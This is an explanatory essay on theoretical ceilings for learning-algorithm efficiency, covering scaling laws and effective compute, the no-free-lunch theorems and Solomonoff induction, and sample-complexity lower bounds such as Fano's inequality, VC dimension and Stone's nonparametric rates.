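# Theoretical limits on how efficient learning algorithms can become

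## What an efficiency ceiling is and how learning efficiency is measured

A learning algorithm adjusts a computer model, example by example, until the model does some task well. Researchers keep finding algorithms that reach the same performance with less computation or fewer examples. According to a 2024 estimate, the computation that language models need to reach a given performance fell by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions behind that fall, but could account for most of it only by extrapolating from small experiments.

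An efficiency ceiling is a level of efficiency that no algorithm can pass. There is little doubt that such ceilings exist. Davidson and Houlden (2025) give the example of a basic calculator in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, noting that no software will ever make one think like a top human expert. It is much less clear where the ceilings lie, and people disagree partly because they measure different things.

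### Training, loss and FLOP

Most of the evidence concerns language models, programs that take in text and predict how it continues. They process text as tokens, pieces of about four characters of English, and at each position they assign a probability to every token that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, adjustable numbers of which a large model has many billions. Training usually starts from random parameters. The training program feeds in a stretch of text, compares the model's probabilities with the tokens that actually followed, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make those tokens more probable. It repeats this with new stretches of text, for trillions of tokens.

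The usual score is the loss, which is the model's average surprise at the next token. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The surprise is 0.69 nats (one bit) if the model gave that token a probability of one half, and 2.3 nats if it gave one tenth. Lower loss is better, and a loss of 1.9 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about one in seven.

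Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as an addition or a multiplication. Since large training runs take 10^23 FLOP or more, people compare them in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, so 4 OOMs is a factor of 10,000.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP. For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, which is 2 FLOP, and computing the correction to each parameter takes about 4 more. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked this rule against a detailed count for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and found it accurate to within 10 per cent. By this rule, training their own model Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

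### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computation or data needed to reach a fixed level of performance, not counting improvements in hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measures the fall in computation. It places models on a single capability scale, built from scores on 38 tests, and fits a straight line on which capability rises by a fixed amount each time training compute grows tenfold. A better algorithm raises the whole line, so progress can be measured as the capability gained at the same compute, about 0.3 units a year on the paper's scale, or as the reduction in compute needed for the same capability, about sixfold a year, with a range of 1 to 50. The range is wide because converting between the two measures requires the slope of the line, and usable data on the slope came from only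 three families of models.

The horizontal saving is used to calculate effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) defines it as the raw computation that would have given the same performance without any algorithmic innovation. Suppose a model takes 10^24 FLOP to train, and two years later a better algorithm gets the same result with 10^23. A developer who still uses 10^24 FLOP now has an effective compute of 10^25, because the old algorithm would have needed ten times as much computation to do as well. If the developer also uses ten times as much physical computation, effective compute rises to 10^26, with one OOM from the algorithm and one from the extra computation. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), algorithms cut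 the computation needed by a factor of three a year, so a run that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors in 2022 would take about 1,000 in 2024.

This arithmetic treats a better algorithm as a single compute multiplier that holds at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues replace the multiplier with a function f(C), defined so that the new algorithm with a compute budget of C/f(C) matches the old algorithm with a budget of C. They trained small LSTMs, a standard design for text before 2017, and small transformers, which displaced them. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. At 2017 compute budgets, their fitted curves give a ratio of about 77. For most of the smaller improvements they tried, the advantage did not grow with scale. So a claim that algorithms have ten OOMs (orders of magnitude) left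 has no definite meaning unless it specifies the starting algorithm and scale.

Under Landauer's bound, the best-known efficiency ceiling on hardware, erasing one bit of memory releases at least k_B T ln 2 of heat (Boltzmann's constant times temperature times 0.69). At room temperature, this allows at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule, which Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) use in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* as a benchmark for machines that reuse their memory. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, assumes ten erasures per FLOP and arrives at a limit of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, compared with about 10^13 today. A better algorithm reduces the number of FLOP a task takes but not the energy each FLOP uses, so this bound is not considered below.

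### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss from the size of the model and the amount of training text. Hoffmann and colleagues, then at the AI company DeepMind, trained more than 400 models and fitted this one:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss an ideal predictor would still have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from the transformer's finite size, which remains even with perfect training. B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a finite number of tokens. In the 2022 fit, E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7, with exponents a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

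With the 6ND rule, the formula can be used to compare training a large model on little text with training a smaller one on more text, using the same compute budget. DeepMind had chosen a large model for its earlier Gopher. Putting both models into the formula gives the following.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Cost by 6ND | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
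| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

At roughly the same budget, the smaller model should perform better, and it did on a wide range of tests. This was a simple form of algorithmic progress, since the main change was how the developers divided the budget.

The 2022 constants have since been corrected. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published figure, refitted the formula, and got E = 1.82, A = 482 and B = 2085, with exponents of 0.35 and 0.37. Part of the difference came from rounding the data exponent in print. The rest arose because the original fitting program stopped too early, as the original team confirmed. Chinchilla's loss is 0.25 nats above E with the 2022 constants and 0.16 above it with the corrected ones, so about a third of the apparent room for improvement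 was an error in the fit.

The exponents matter even more. With b = 0.28, halving the data penalty takes twelve times as many tokens; with 0.37 it takes between six and seven times as many. Hoffmann and colleagues mention a known bound for methods that learn by small corrections from a stream of samples, as these models do, under which the penalty can shrink no faster than one over the square root of D. At that exponent, 0.5, halving the penalty would take four times as many tokens. An algorithm can improve by lowering A or B, which helps by a fixed proportion at every scale, or by raising an exponent, which helps more in larger runs.

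### Which resource a limit concerns

A learner can use fewer examples, less computation, fewer parameters, or fewer bits to store each parameter. The 6ND rule relates the first three, but only for this style of training. It does not include the number of bits per parameter. Storing Chinchilla's parameters in 4 bits each instead of 16 would shrink them from 140 gigabytes to 35 without reducing the number of training tokens.

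A limit on one resource therefore need not limit another. A proof that every learner needs a million examples for some task leaves open whether a learner can process them in a second or needs a century. Similarly, a model may have enough capacity to store all the facts it needs and still require trillions of tokens to learn them.

*Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that save one resource at a time and finds that they often move the bottleneck to another. For example, selecting training examples carefully reduces the number of tokens, but the selection can take too much memory or time to be practical. The paper also finds that in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on narrower material, memory on the chip is often scarcer than FLOP. A ceiling on tokens that assumes unlimited memory may therefore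 be correct but far beyond what any real machine could approach.

### How firm a limit can be

The firmest limits are theorems, because they cover every algorithm that meets their conditions, including algorithms that nobody has invented yet. An algorithm that doesn't meet the conditions may be able to exceed the limit. For example, the square-root bound above holds for learners that make small corrections from samples, but it may not hold for learners that work in some other way.

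Other theorems depend on an unproved assumption, typically that a certain mathematical problem has no fast solution. Much of cryptography relies on similar assumptions, and few specialists expect the main ones to be false. If one were false, the theorems that assume it would no longer establish a ceiling.

The human brain gives a lower bound on the efficiency ceiling. Davidson and Houlden put the brain's computation at about 10^15 FLOP per second over 30 years, or 10^24 FLOP of lifetime learning compute. If that is about right, some learning procedure can produce a human expert for 10^24 FLOP, so the ceiling must be at least as high as the brain's efficiency. This does not show whether a more efficient procedure is possible, so it is a mistake to treat the brain as the ceiling.

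The last kind of estimate is a guess, sometimes a careful one. Davidson and Houlden put the limits of software 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (OOMs) beyond a future AI system that can do all the work of AI researchers, and they say this figure involves "a fair amount of guesswork". Forethought's note gives about 12 OOMs from a slightly different starting point. Its estimate for the whole range beyond human learning comes from Davidson and Houlden, so the two figures should count as one opinion.

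### Upward and downward limits

The upward question is how much more capability better algorithms could get from a fixed amount of compute. The downward question is how little compute they could need for a fixed capability. For small improvements the answers are nearly interchangeable, as the two readings of the straight line above suggest, but over many OOMs they diverge.

Davidson and Houlden think the downward limits could be much closer, because, as they explain in a footnote, reducing the computation used for training runs into very hard limits. Nobody could train a system with general human abilities on the computation that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, uses for a single pass through its network. They assume that their future system takes 10^28 FLOP to train, and sixteen OOMs below that is 10^12 FLOP. By the 6ND rule, that is enough to train a model with a million parameters on about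 170,000 tokens, the length of one long novel. It is very hard to believe that any algorithm could produce an expert researcher from so small a model and so little data.

Counting upward has no such obvious limit, but the count can't be checked. A gain of 16 orders of magnitude on a run of 10^28 FLOP means matching what today's kind of algorithm would do with 10^44 FLOP. Nobody will ever run that comparison, so the upward figure is necessarily an extrapolation.

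Davidson and Houlden's total of 6 to 16 OOMs combines downward and upward comparisons. The first 2 to 6 OOMs, from their future system to human learning, compare the training compute needed for equal ability, which is a downward comparison. They explicitly treat the other 4 to 10, beyond human learning, as upward. The total therefore can't be used to estimate how much less compute a system of fixed ability might need, and their own reasoning suggests that this reduction is probably a good deal smaller.

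## Why any ceiling depends on the tasks: the no-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, show that if every logically possible task counts equally, all learning algorithms do equally well on average, and no better than guessing. This rules out finding a fully general efficiency ceiling by identifying the best algorithm and working out how many examples or how much computation it needs. Any ceiling therefore applies only to a specified set of tasks.

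Ray Solomonoff's theory from the 1960s is the most ambitious attempt at such a description. It defines a learner that expects data a short computer program could have produced. This learner is optimal in a precise sense, but no computer can run it.

### The smallest case

Suppose three inputs each have a label of 0 or 1, which makes eight possible labellings. A learner receives the labels of the first two inputs and has to predict the third. One learner, the repeater, predicts that the third label will equal the second. Another, the contrarian, predicts that the two will differ.

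| Labelling | Repeater's guess for the third | Contrarian's guess for the third | Who is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | Repeater |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | Contrarian |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | Contrarian |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | Repeater |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | Repeater |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | Contrarian |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | Contrarian |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | Repeater |

Each learner is right for four of the eight labellings. Whichever two labels a learner has received, exactly two labellings fit them, one ending in 0 and one ending in 1. Any guess is right for one of these and wrong for the other, so every possible learner averages 50 per cent.

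The same counting argument works at any size. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example in which inputs and labels are both whole numbers from 0 to 18, and the learner knows that 4 maps to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these three observations. Most people would guess that 0 maps to 0, but exactly one in nineteen of these functions sends it there. Another nineteenth send 0 to 9, including one given by a fairly simple cubic formula.

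### The two theorems

Wolpert's 1996 theorem covers supervised learning, in which a learner receives inputs with their labels and must predict the labels of other inputs. It makes four assumptions:

- The average runs over all possible rules that link inputs to labels, with equal weight.
- Only errors on inputs outside the training set count, because a learner could get the others right by memorising them.
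- Every wrong answer costs the same.
- The learner's predictions depend on the training data and nothing else.

Under these conditions any two algorithms have the same expected error, whatever the training set. With two labels, that error is one half.

The assumption about equal costs matters for language models because researchers usually score them by log loss. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, note that the theorem can fail for other ways of scoring. For example, a learner that always gives each of two labels a probability of one half has a log loss of 1 bit. A learner that gives its preferred label a probability of 0.9 is right half the time when averaged over all possible tasks, and its mean loss is about 1.74 bits. Learners therefore differ in average loss, but the one with the lowest loss ignores its training data and always predicts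 one half.

Wolpert and Macready's 1997 theorem covers optimisation, the search for an input that gives a function a high or low value. The algorithm evaluates the function at one point at a time, never repeating a point, and uses the values found so far to choose the next. Performance can be any measure that depends only on those values. Every such algorithm has the same average performance over all possible functions, weighted equally. An algorithm that always heads towards higher values finds them no faster, on average, than one that heads towards lower values. The theorem counts only evaluations of the function, not the computation used to choose each point.

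### What the theorems leave open

Weighting all labellings equally is equivalent to setting each label by a separate coin toss. The training labels then carry no information about the others, so there is nothing to learn. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the example of a sky that has been blue for a thousand years. Under equal weighting, it is just as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

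The most efficient learner in such a world does no training and performs at chance, using zero FLOP. The transformer's large advantage over the LSTM would also disappear in this average. That advantage exists because people use both designs on text, which has patterns that a series of coin tosses lacks.

The theorems imply that no learner is best when all tasks are weighted equally, but one could still be best on the tasks people actually meet. For example, if the world contained only the four labellings in which the third label equals the second, the repeater would always be right.

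A weaker claim holds without any weighting of tasks. Sterkenburg and Grünwald state that for any learner that works from data alone, there is some task on which it does badly and another such learner does well. In a standard textbook version, if the training set covers at most half of the inputs, every learner has some task on which its expected error is at least a quarter, even though another learner makes no errors on it. That other learner can simply be a program that always outputs the correct labelling for that task.

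### Wolpert's defence and the reply

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, uses the uniform average over tasks to make a more general point, and never claimed that real tasks are uniformly distributed. Let P(f) be the probability that the true function is f. An algorithm's expected performance is then the sum, over all functions, of P(f) times its performance on f, so it does well if it performs well on likely functions. Pointing out that real tasks are not uniformly distributed doesn't justify any particular algorithm, because one still has to specify P(f) and show that the algorithm suits it. Wolpert also proves that all algorithms perform equally when averaged over all possible choices of P(f).

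Wolpert's main example is cross-validation, in which a researcher holds back part of the data, tests several learners on it and keeps the best. Anti-cross-validation follows the same steps but keeps the worst. The two procedures do equally well when averaged over all tasks. Hardly anyone would choose anti-cross-validation, but according to Wolpert nobody has formalised the assumption about the world that would justify preferring cross-validation.

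Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that averaging over all choices of P(f) repeats the uniform assumption at a higher level, where Wolpert still has to justify it. They accept that a learner working from data alone must have a built-in bias. But many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model, meaning a set of hypotheses that the user chooses for the task at hand. Bayesian learning, for instance, requires a prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis before any data arrive. Such methods provably do well relative to whatever model the user supplies. The user then has to justify the model only for that task, without making assumptions about the universe as a whole.

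I think this reply works as a defence of ordinary practice and fits how researchers prove ceilings. Bounds for a fixed class of hypotheses, which the next section covers, are relative to a model in the same sense. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) finds the same dependence in methods that weight hypotheses in advance instead of ruling some out. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) instead limits how evenly probability can be spread over tasks, as measured by Rényi entropy. If the entropy is known to be small, the original theorem no longer applies, but the paper proves a new no-free-lunch theorem for uneven distributions.

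### Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff's prior

The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length, in bits, of the shortest program in some fixed programming language that outputs it. A million zeros have a low complexity because a short loop prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program does much better than listing them. Most strings are like the coin tosses, since fewer than one in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. A uniform average over tasks is therefore almost entirely an average over tasks with no pattern.

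Solomonoff turned this into a prior. His prior probability M(x) is the chance that a universal computer, one that can run any program, prints output beginning with x when its program is chosen by coin tosses. A particular program of length ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^−ℓ, so data that a short program can print get a high probability. The learner predicts the next bit after x by comparing M(x followed by 1) with M(x).

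To derive the guarantee, suppose a computable source with a K-bit description assigns the data x a probability μ(x). The prior includes that source with a weight of about 2^−K, so M(x) is at least 2^−K × μ(x). Taking negative logarithms shows that the learner's total loss exceeds the source's by at most K bits, however long the data run. If the data come from μ, the total expected squared error in the predicted probabilities is also at most about 0.35 × K. Solomonoff stated his bound in terms of this squared error.

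Suppose, purely for illustration, that a 100-megabyte program captured the process behind written text. The total excess loss of Solomonoff's learner would then be at most 8 × 10^8 bits, or about 0.0006 bits per token over the 1.4 trillion tokens that Chinchilla trained on. This bound is why Solomonoff's learner is the usual candidate for an optimal learner, but it is optimal only in its use of data, and it uses unlimited computation.

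### Why no computer can run it

No computable predictor can keep its total loss within a fixed amount of every other computable predictor's. The philosopher Hilary Putnam found this obstacle in 1963, and *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version of his proof. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. A computer can generate this sequence because it can run the predictor. The predictor loses at least one bit at every step, while a program that generates the sequence predicts it perfectly, so the gap between their losses grows without limit. Solomonoff's learner does stay within a fixed amount of every computable predictor, so it cannot be computable.

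The rival can be an ordinary program. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that a program making the opposite predictions with high confidence takes about as long to run as the original. Adding this rival to the mixture helps, but someone can then build another.

One can approximate Solomonoff's learner by cutting off programs that run too long. Sterkenburg objects that every such approximation loses the ability to succeed on every computable pattern, which was the one property that made the ideal attractive.

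### Why the constant depends on the machine

The complexity K also depends on the programming language, or equivalently on the reference machine that runs the programs. By the invariance theorem, switching between universal machines changes K by at most the length of an interpreter that lets one simulate the other. This length is fixed, so it stops mattering over an endless stream of data.

For a particular finite dataset, the choice of machine can matter arbitrarily much. Someone could design a machine on which a one-bit program prints the whole of *Hamlet*, or on which 0, 0, 1 is simpler than 0, 0, 0. Universal priors can take any shape on sequences of a given length. The no-free-lunch problem therefore remains, as the problem of choosing a machine.

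### Do real data and real networks favour simplicity?

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that the choice matters little in practice, because real data are simple and neural networks tend toward simple answers. Their first evidence is that a trained classifier can compress the labels in a dataset, since good predictions leave few bits to record. They added those bits to the bits needed to describe the network itself. For most of their datasets, which included tables and photographs, the total was far smaller than the number of bits needed to list the labels, and this would almost never happen with random labels.

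They then took tables on subjects such as airline delays, turned each row into a small image and trained a network designed for photographs on these images. Which pixels were next to each other had no meaning, but the network still predicted well. A guaranteed upper limit on its error, calculated from only its training error and compressed size, was close to its actual error.

Language models gave similar results. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, assigned exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas. That could reflect the human text in its training data, so the team also tested untrained GPT-2 models with random parameters. These produced short repeating patterns far more often than expected by chance. However, the patterns were only ten symbols long, and repetition is only a small part of simplicity.

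Sterkenburg discusses a similar result from a 2025 experiment by Mingard and colleagues, in which networks with random parameters mostly computed functions that a standard compression method can shorten. He finds this interesting but doubts that it has much to do with Solomonoff. Every predictor favours whatever is short in some code, so calling its bias "simplicity" explains little until one says which code. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) likewise treats a preference for simple models as a substantive assumption that includes the choice of language.

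Ebtekar and colleagues agree with Goldblum's team about the data but argue that past success cannot settle the matter. They treat each past task as one example in a larger learning problem, so the same counting argument applies. After any number of three-input tasks, all eight labellings are equally common among the possibilities for the next one. The same applies to evolution. In their toy model, creatures with randomly chosen responses go through three days of selection, and the survivors do no better than chance on the fourth.

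Their own answer is to measure simplicity from an "information vantage point", meaning everything the learner can already look up. The text of *Hamlet* is long to write out, but someone with access to a library can specify it in a few words. They give Solomonoff's learner access to all this background information and prove that a rival's total loss can be lower by at most the number of bits of information the rival's code contains about the data beyond that background, plus a small constant. This deals with the worry about the machine fairly well, since any language the learner can look up takes very few bits to specify. The result guarantees that no rival without inside information will do much better than the learner, but not that the learner will predict well. It also sets no limit on computation.

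### Answers built into the algorithm

Training efficiency is performance per unit of training computation. A program could contain Chinchilla's 70 billion trained parameters and output them when run. It would use no training tokens and no FLOP, so its efficiency by this measure would be infinite. Testing it on fresh text wouldn't reveal this, because the parameters predict new text as well as Chinchilla does. Unless a further rule excludes such programs, training efficiency has no ceiling on any fixed task.

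One rule is to count the length of the algorithm. At 16 bits each, Chinchilla's parameters take up about 1.1 × 10^12 bits. The code for a good learner can be tiny by comparison. Goldblum and colleagues mention an image classifier, close to the best of its time, that fits in 280 characters. That code calls a large software library, so one also has to decide what counts as background. Once that is settled, the bound of Ebtekar and colleagues implies that each bit of advantage in total loss requires the code to contain at least one bit of information about the data.

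A program's length is a poor guide to how much computation it needs, though. To read messages enciphered with a secret 128-bit key, a learner without the key may have to try up to 3 × 10^38 possibilities, while a program that contains the key tries none and is only 16 bytes longer. A ceiling on computation must also include the search that found the algorithm. Ebtekar and colleagues make the related point that a learner in 1960 could in principle have found the transformer, given unlimited computation to search for it.

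How much of the search's compute to count toward each training run is partly a matter of convention. If a search takes 10^26 FLOP and a thousand training runs use the result, each run's share is 10^23. With enough reuse the share falls towards zero, and the same is true of the compute used to train parameters that many developers download and adapt. The estimates of algorithmic progress in the previous section include the training run but not the experiments behind it. This is reasonable for comparing two short training programs, but not for comparing one of them with a finished model.

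This also affects the lower limits. The earlier judgement that 10^12 FLOP could not train an expert researcher holds only for learners that start with little information, since copying a trillion stored parameters from a file takes no FLOP. Comparisons with people also have to account for the information they inherit, which is limited by the size of the genome.

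## How many examples any learner needs

For a specified set of tasks, theorists can prove that any learner, even one with unlimited computation, needs at least a certain number of examples to reach a stated accuracy. This minimum is called the sample complexity. For some tasks it is modest, but no known algorithm can learn from the examples quickly.

### Counting possibilities

Suppose the right answer is one of M equally likely possibilities. Identifying it takes log2 M bits, because a yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of possibilities that remain. A million possibilities therefore require 20 such answers. If each example has a label of 0 or 1, 19 examples can produce only about 524,000 different sets of labels, so any learner that always draws the same conclusion from the same data can reach at most about 524,000 of the million conclusions.

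Fano's inequality extends this argument to unreliable data and to learners that sometimes fail. If the examples carry I bits of information about the right answer, the probability of a wrong conclusion is at least

1 − (I + 1)/log2 M

When examples are independent and each carries at most b bits, n of them carry at most nb. To keep the failure probability down to p, a learner therefore needs

n ≥ ((1 − p) log2 M − 1)/b

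Noise makes b smaller. If it flips each label with probability 0.4, a label carries at most 0.029 bits. Finding the right answer among a million possibilities with a 1 per cent chance of failure then takes at least 645 examples, compared with about 20 when the labels are clean. Gentile and Helmbold use a similar information-theoretic method for noisy labels and improve on earlier bounds by constant or logarithmic factors.

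Most learners only have to be approximately right. To find a lower bound on the number of examples they need, theorists choose a large set of rules, any two of which differ by more than twice the permitted error. An answer within the permitted error of the true rule can't be that close to any other rule in the set, so it identifies the true one. The learner therefore needs at least as many examples as Fano's inequality gives for identifying the true rule.

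### VC dimension

When a set of rules is infinite, like the set of straight lines that might separate two groups of points, log2 M gives no useful answer. Theorists then use the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Three points at the corners of a triangle have eight labellings, and for each one some straight line separates the 1s from the 0s. Any four points have a labelling that no line can produce. In a square, for example, no line separates one diagonal pair of corners from the other. Straight lines in a plane therefore have a VC dimension of 3, and linear classifiers, which divide n-dimensional space with a flat surface, have a VC dimension of n + 1.

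The standard bounds apply to "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner receives randomly drawn examples with correct labels. With probability at least 1 − p, it must produce a rule whose error on new inputs from the same source is at most e. It has to do this for every source of inputs, whichever rule in the set determines the correct labels.

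In 1989, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues proved in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* that any such learner needs at least (d − 1)/(32e) examples when e is at most 1/8 and p is at most 1/100, where d is the VC dimension. Their proof takes d inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. One input is very common, and the other d − 1 share a total probability of 8e. A sample of (d − 1)/(32e) examples contains, on average, (d − 1)/4 draws of the rare inputs, so it usually misses at least half of them. As in the earlier three-input example, any answer for a missed input is wrong for half of the rules that fit the data. For such a sample, the average error is therefore at least a quarter of 8e, or 2e, which is twice the allowed error.

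An older bound, of about (1/e) ln(1/p), accounts for the chance of an unlucky sample. Together, the two bounds show that a learner needs on the order of (d + ln 1/p)/e examples.

Linear classifiers in 1,000 dimensions have a VC dimension of 1,001. If the permitted error is 1 per cent, any learner needs at least 1,000/(32 × 0.01) = 3,125 examples. The bound for unlucky samples, at a failure probability of 1 per cent, gives only 456. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) improved the constant 32 by a factor of 8/3, which raises the minimum to about 8,300. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues also give a version for average error, under which about 18,400 examples are necessary.

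Any algorithm that returns a rule fitting all its examples needs at most on the order of (d ln(1/e) + ln(1/p))/e examples to succeed. This exceeds the lower bound by a factor of up to ln(1/e), which is 4.6 at 1 per cent error. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) removed that factor with an algorithm that trains many classifiers on overlapping parts of the data and takes a majority vote. Theorists therefore know the minimum number of examples for this problem to within a constant factor.

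### When no rule is perfect

Often no rule in the set fits the data perfectly, because the labels are noisy or the set is too simple. The learner then needs on the order of (d + ln 1/p)/e² examples to come within e of the best available rule. The e is squared because an average over n random samples differs from its true value by about 1/√n. For the same reason, telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 51 per cent of the time takes thousands of tosses. Leaving out constants, the linear classifier in this case needs about 10 million examples instead of 100,000.

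Choosing the rule with the fewest mistakes on the training data meets this bound. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) credits the proof to sharper probability techniques from the 1990s. However, the bound allows for the best rule being very bad. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, study how the number of examples needed depends on the best rule's error, τ. The number is then of order τd/e² + d/e, ignoring p. If the best linear classifier errs on 1 per cent of inputs, the number falls from 10 million to about 200,000, and if it errs on 10 per cent, to about 1.1 million. Choosing the rule with the fewest mistakes uses slightly more examples than necessary when τ is small, and Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy give a more complicated algorithm that avoids most of this excess.

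All these bounds assume that examples arrive at random. Suppose a learner has to find a threshold between 0 and 1, where every input below it has label 0 and every input above it has label 1. With random examples, it needs on the order of 100 to locate the threshold to within 1 per cent. If it can choose its inputs, it can ask about the midpoint, then the midpoint of the remaining half, and so on, finishing in seven questions. Locating one of 100 positions takes log2 100 = 6.6 bits, so the counting argument allows almost no improvement on seven. Random examples are less efficient because once the learner roughly knows the threshold, it can predict most of the labels, and those labels supply almost no information.

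### Smoothness and the number of inputs

Many tasks require a learner to estimate a quantity, such as a price or a probability, from noisy examples. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, found the best possible rate for this. If the true function has d input variables and smoothness s, meaning that one can differentiate it s times, the squared error of the best method falls as

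n^(−2s/(2s+d))

The case s = 1 shows why. A simple method divides the input space into small boxes and averages the examples in each. The squared error has two parts, one from the variation of the function within a box and one from the noise in the average. To halve the first part, the method has to shrink the side of each box by a factor of √2, which multiplies the number of boxes by 2^5 = 32 when d = 10. Halving the noise part takes twice as many examples in each box, so the method needs 64 times as many examples in total. When d = 100, it needs 2^50 times as many boxes and 2^51 times as many examples.

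| Smoothness s | Input variables d | Exponent | Data needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 2.8 times |
| 1 | 10 | 0.17 | 64 times |
| 1 | 100 | 0.02 | 2.3 × 10^15 times |
| 10 | 100 | 0.17 | 64 times |
| 50 | 100 | 0.50 | 4 times |

In the third case, even a learner that started from a single example would need 2.3 × 10^15 examples to halve its error, about 1,600 times the number of tokens in Chinchilla's training text. This growth with d is the curse of dimensionality. It can disappear if the function is smooth enough, because only the ratio of d to s matters.

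Language models do far better than the worst case. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, the penalty for finite data falls as the number of training tokens raised to the power −0.37. With s = 1, Stone's rate has that exponent when the input dimension d is about 3.4, yet a language model's input can be thousands of tokens long. The comparison is rough because Stone's rate is for squared error and the Chinchilla formula is for log loss, but excess log loss behaves much like squared error once the predictions are close to the truth.

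### Why real data are easier

Stone's rate applies to the hardest functions with a given smoothness, and real data differ from these in two main ways.

Real-world data usually have a low intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent directions in which they vary. Each photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, consists of 3,072 numbers, but most combinations of that many numbers look like static. The intrinsic dimension of these photographs, as measured inside one network, is about 8.

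Second, many functions split into simpler parts. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, trained networks to imitate the sum of two functions, one of three variables and one of six. As the networks grew, their error fell about as fast as it did for the six-variable function alone, although the data varied in nine directions. By the same logic, if a function of 100 variables were a sum of ten functions of 10 variables each, a learner that exploited this could halve its error with about 64 times the data instead of 2^51 times.

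Depth may help a network find such structure. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) expect shallow networks and n-gram models, which count short word sequences, to suffer from the curse of dimensionality as the text they must consider gets longer, but argue that deep networks can avoid it.

### Scaling exponents from intrinsic dimension

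Sharma and Kaplan used intrinsic dimension to explain scaling laws. They assume that a network with N parameters divides data of intrinsic dimension d into about N regions and fits a flat surface in each. The width of each region is then proportional to N^(−1/d). The error of a flat fit to a smooth function is proportional to the width squared, and the loss is proportional to the error squared. So the loss should fall as N^(−4/d), at least when training data are plentiful.

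They tested this by training small networks to imitate a random "teacher" network with between 2 and 19 inputs. They obtained an exponent α from the fall in loss and compared 4/α with the intrinsic dimension measured inside the trained networks. The two agreed closely, and also agreed for networks trained on CIFAR-10. For GPT-2, 4/α was about 53 but the measured dimension was above 90. They measured dimension by comparing each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. This method becomes unreliable above about 20 dimensions, where it usually gives an underestimate.

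Sharma and Kaplan treat 4/d as a minimum for the exponent, so the GPT-2 result doesn't contradict them. But their estimate of 53 for d came from an exponent of 0.076, which was fitted without separating out the irreducible loss. The corrected Chinchilla formula does separate it and has an exponent of 0.35 for model size, so the same calculation gives only about 11. The minimum still holds, but for language it is too far below the actual exponent to explain much.

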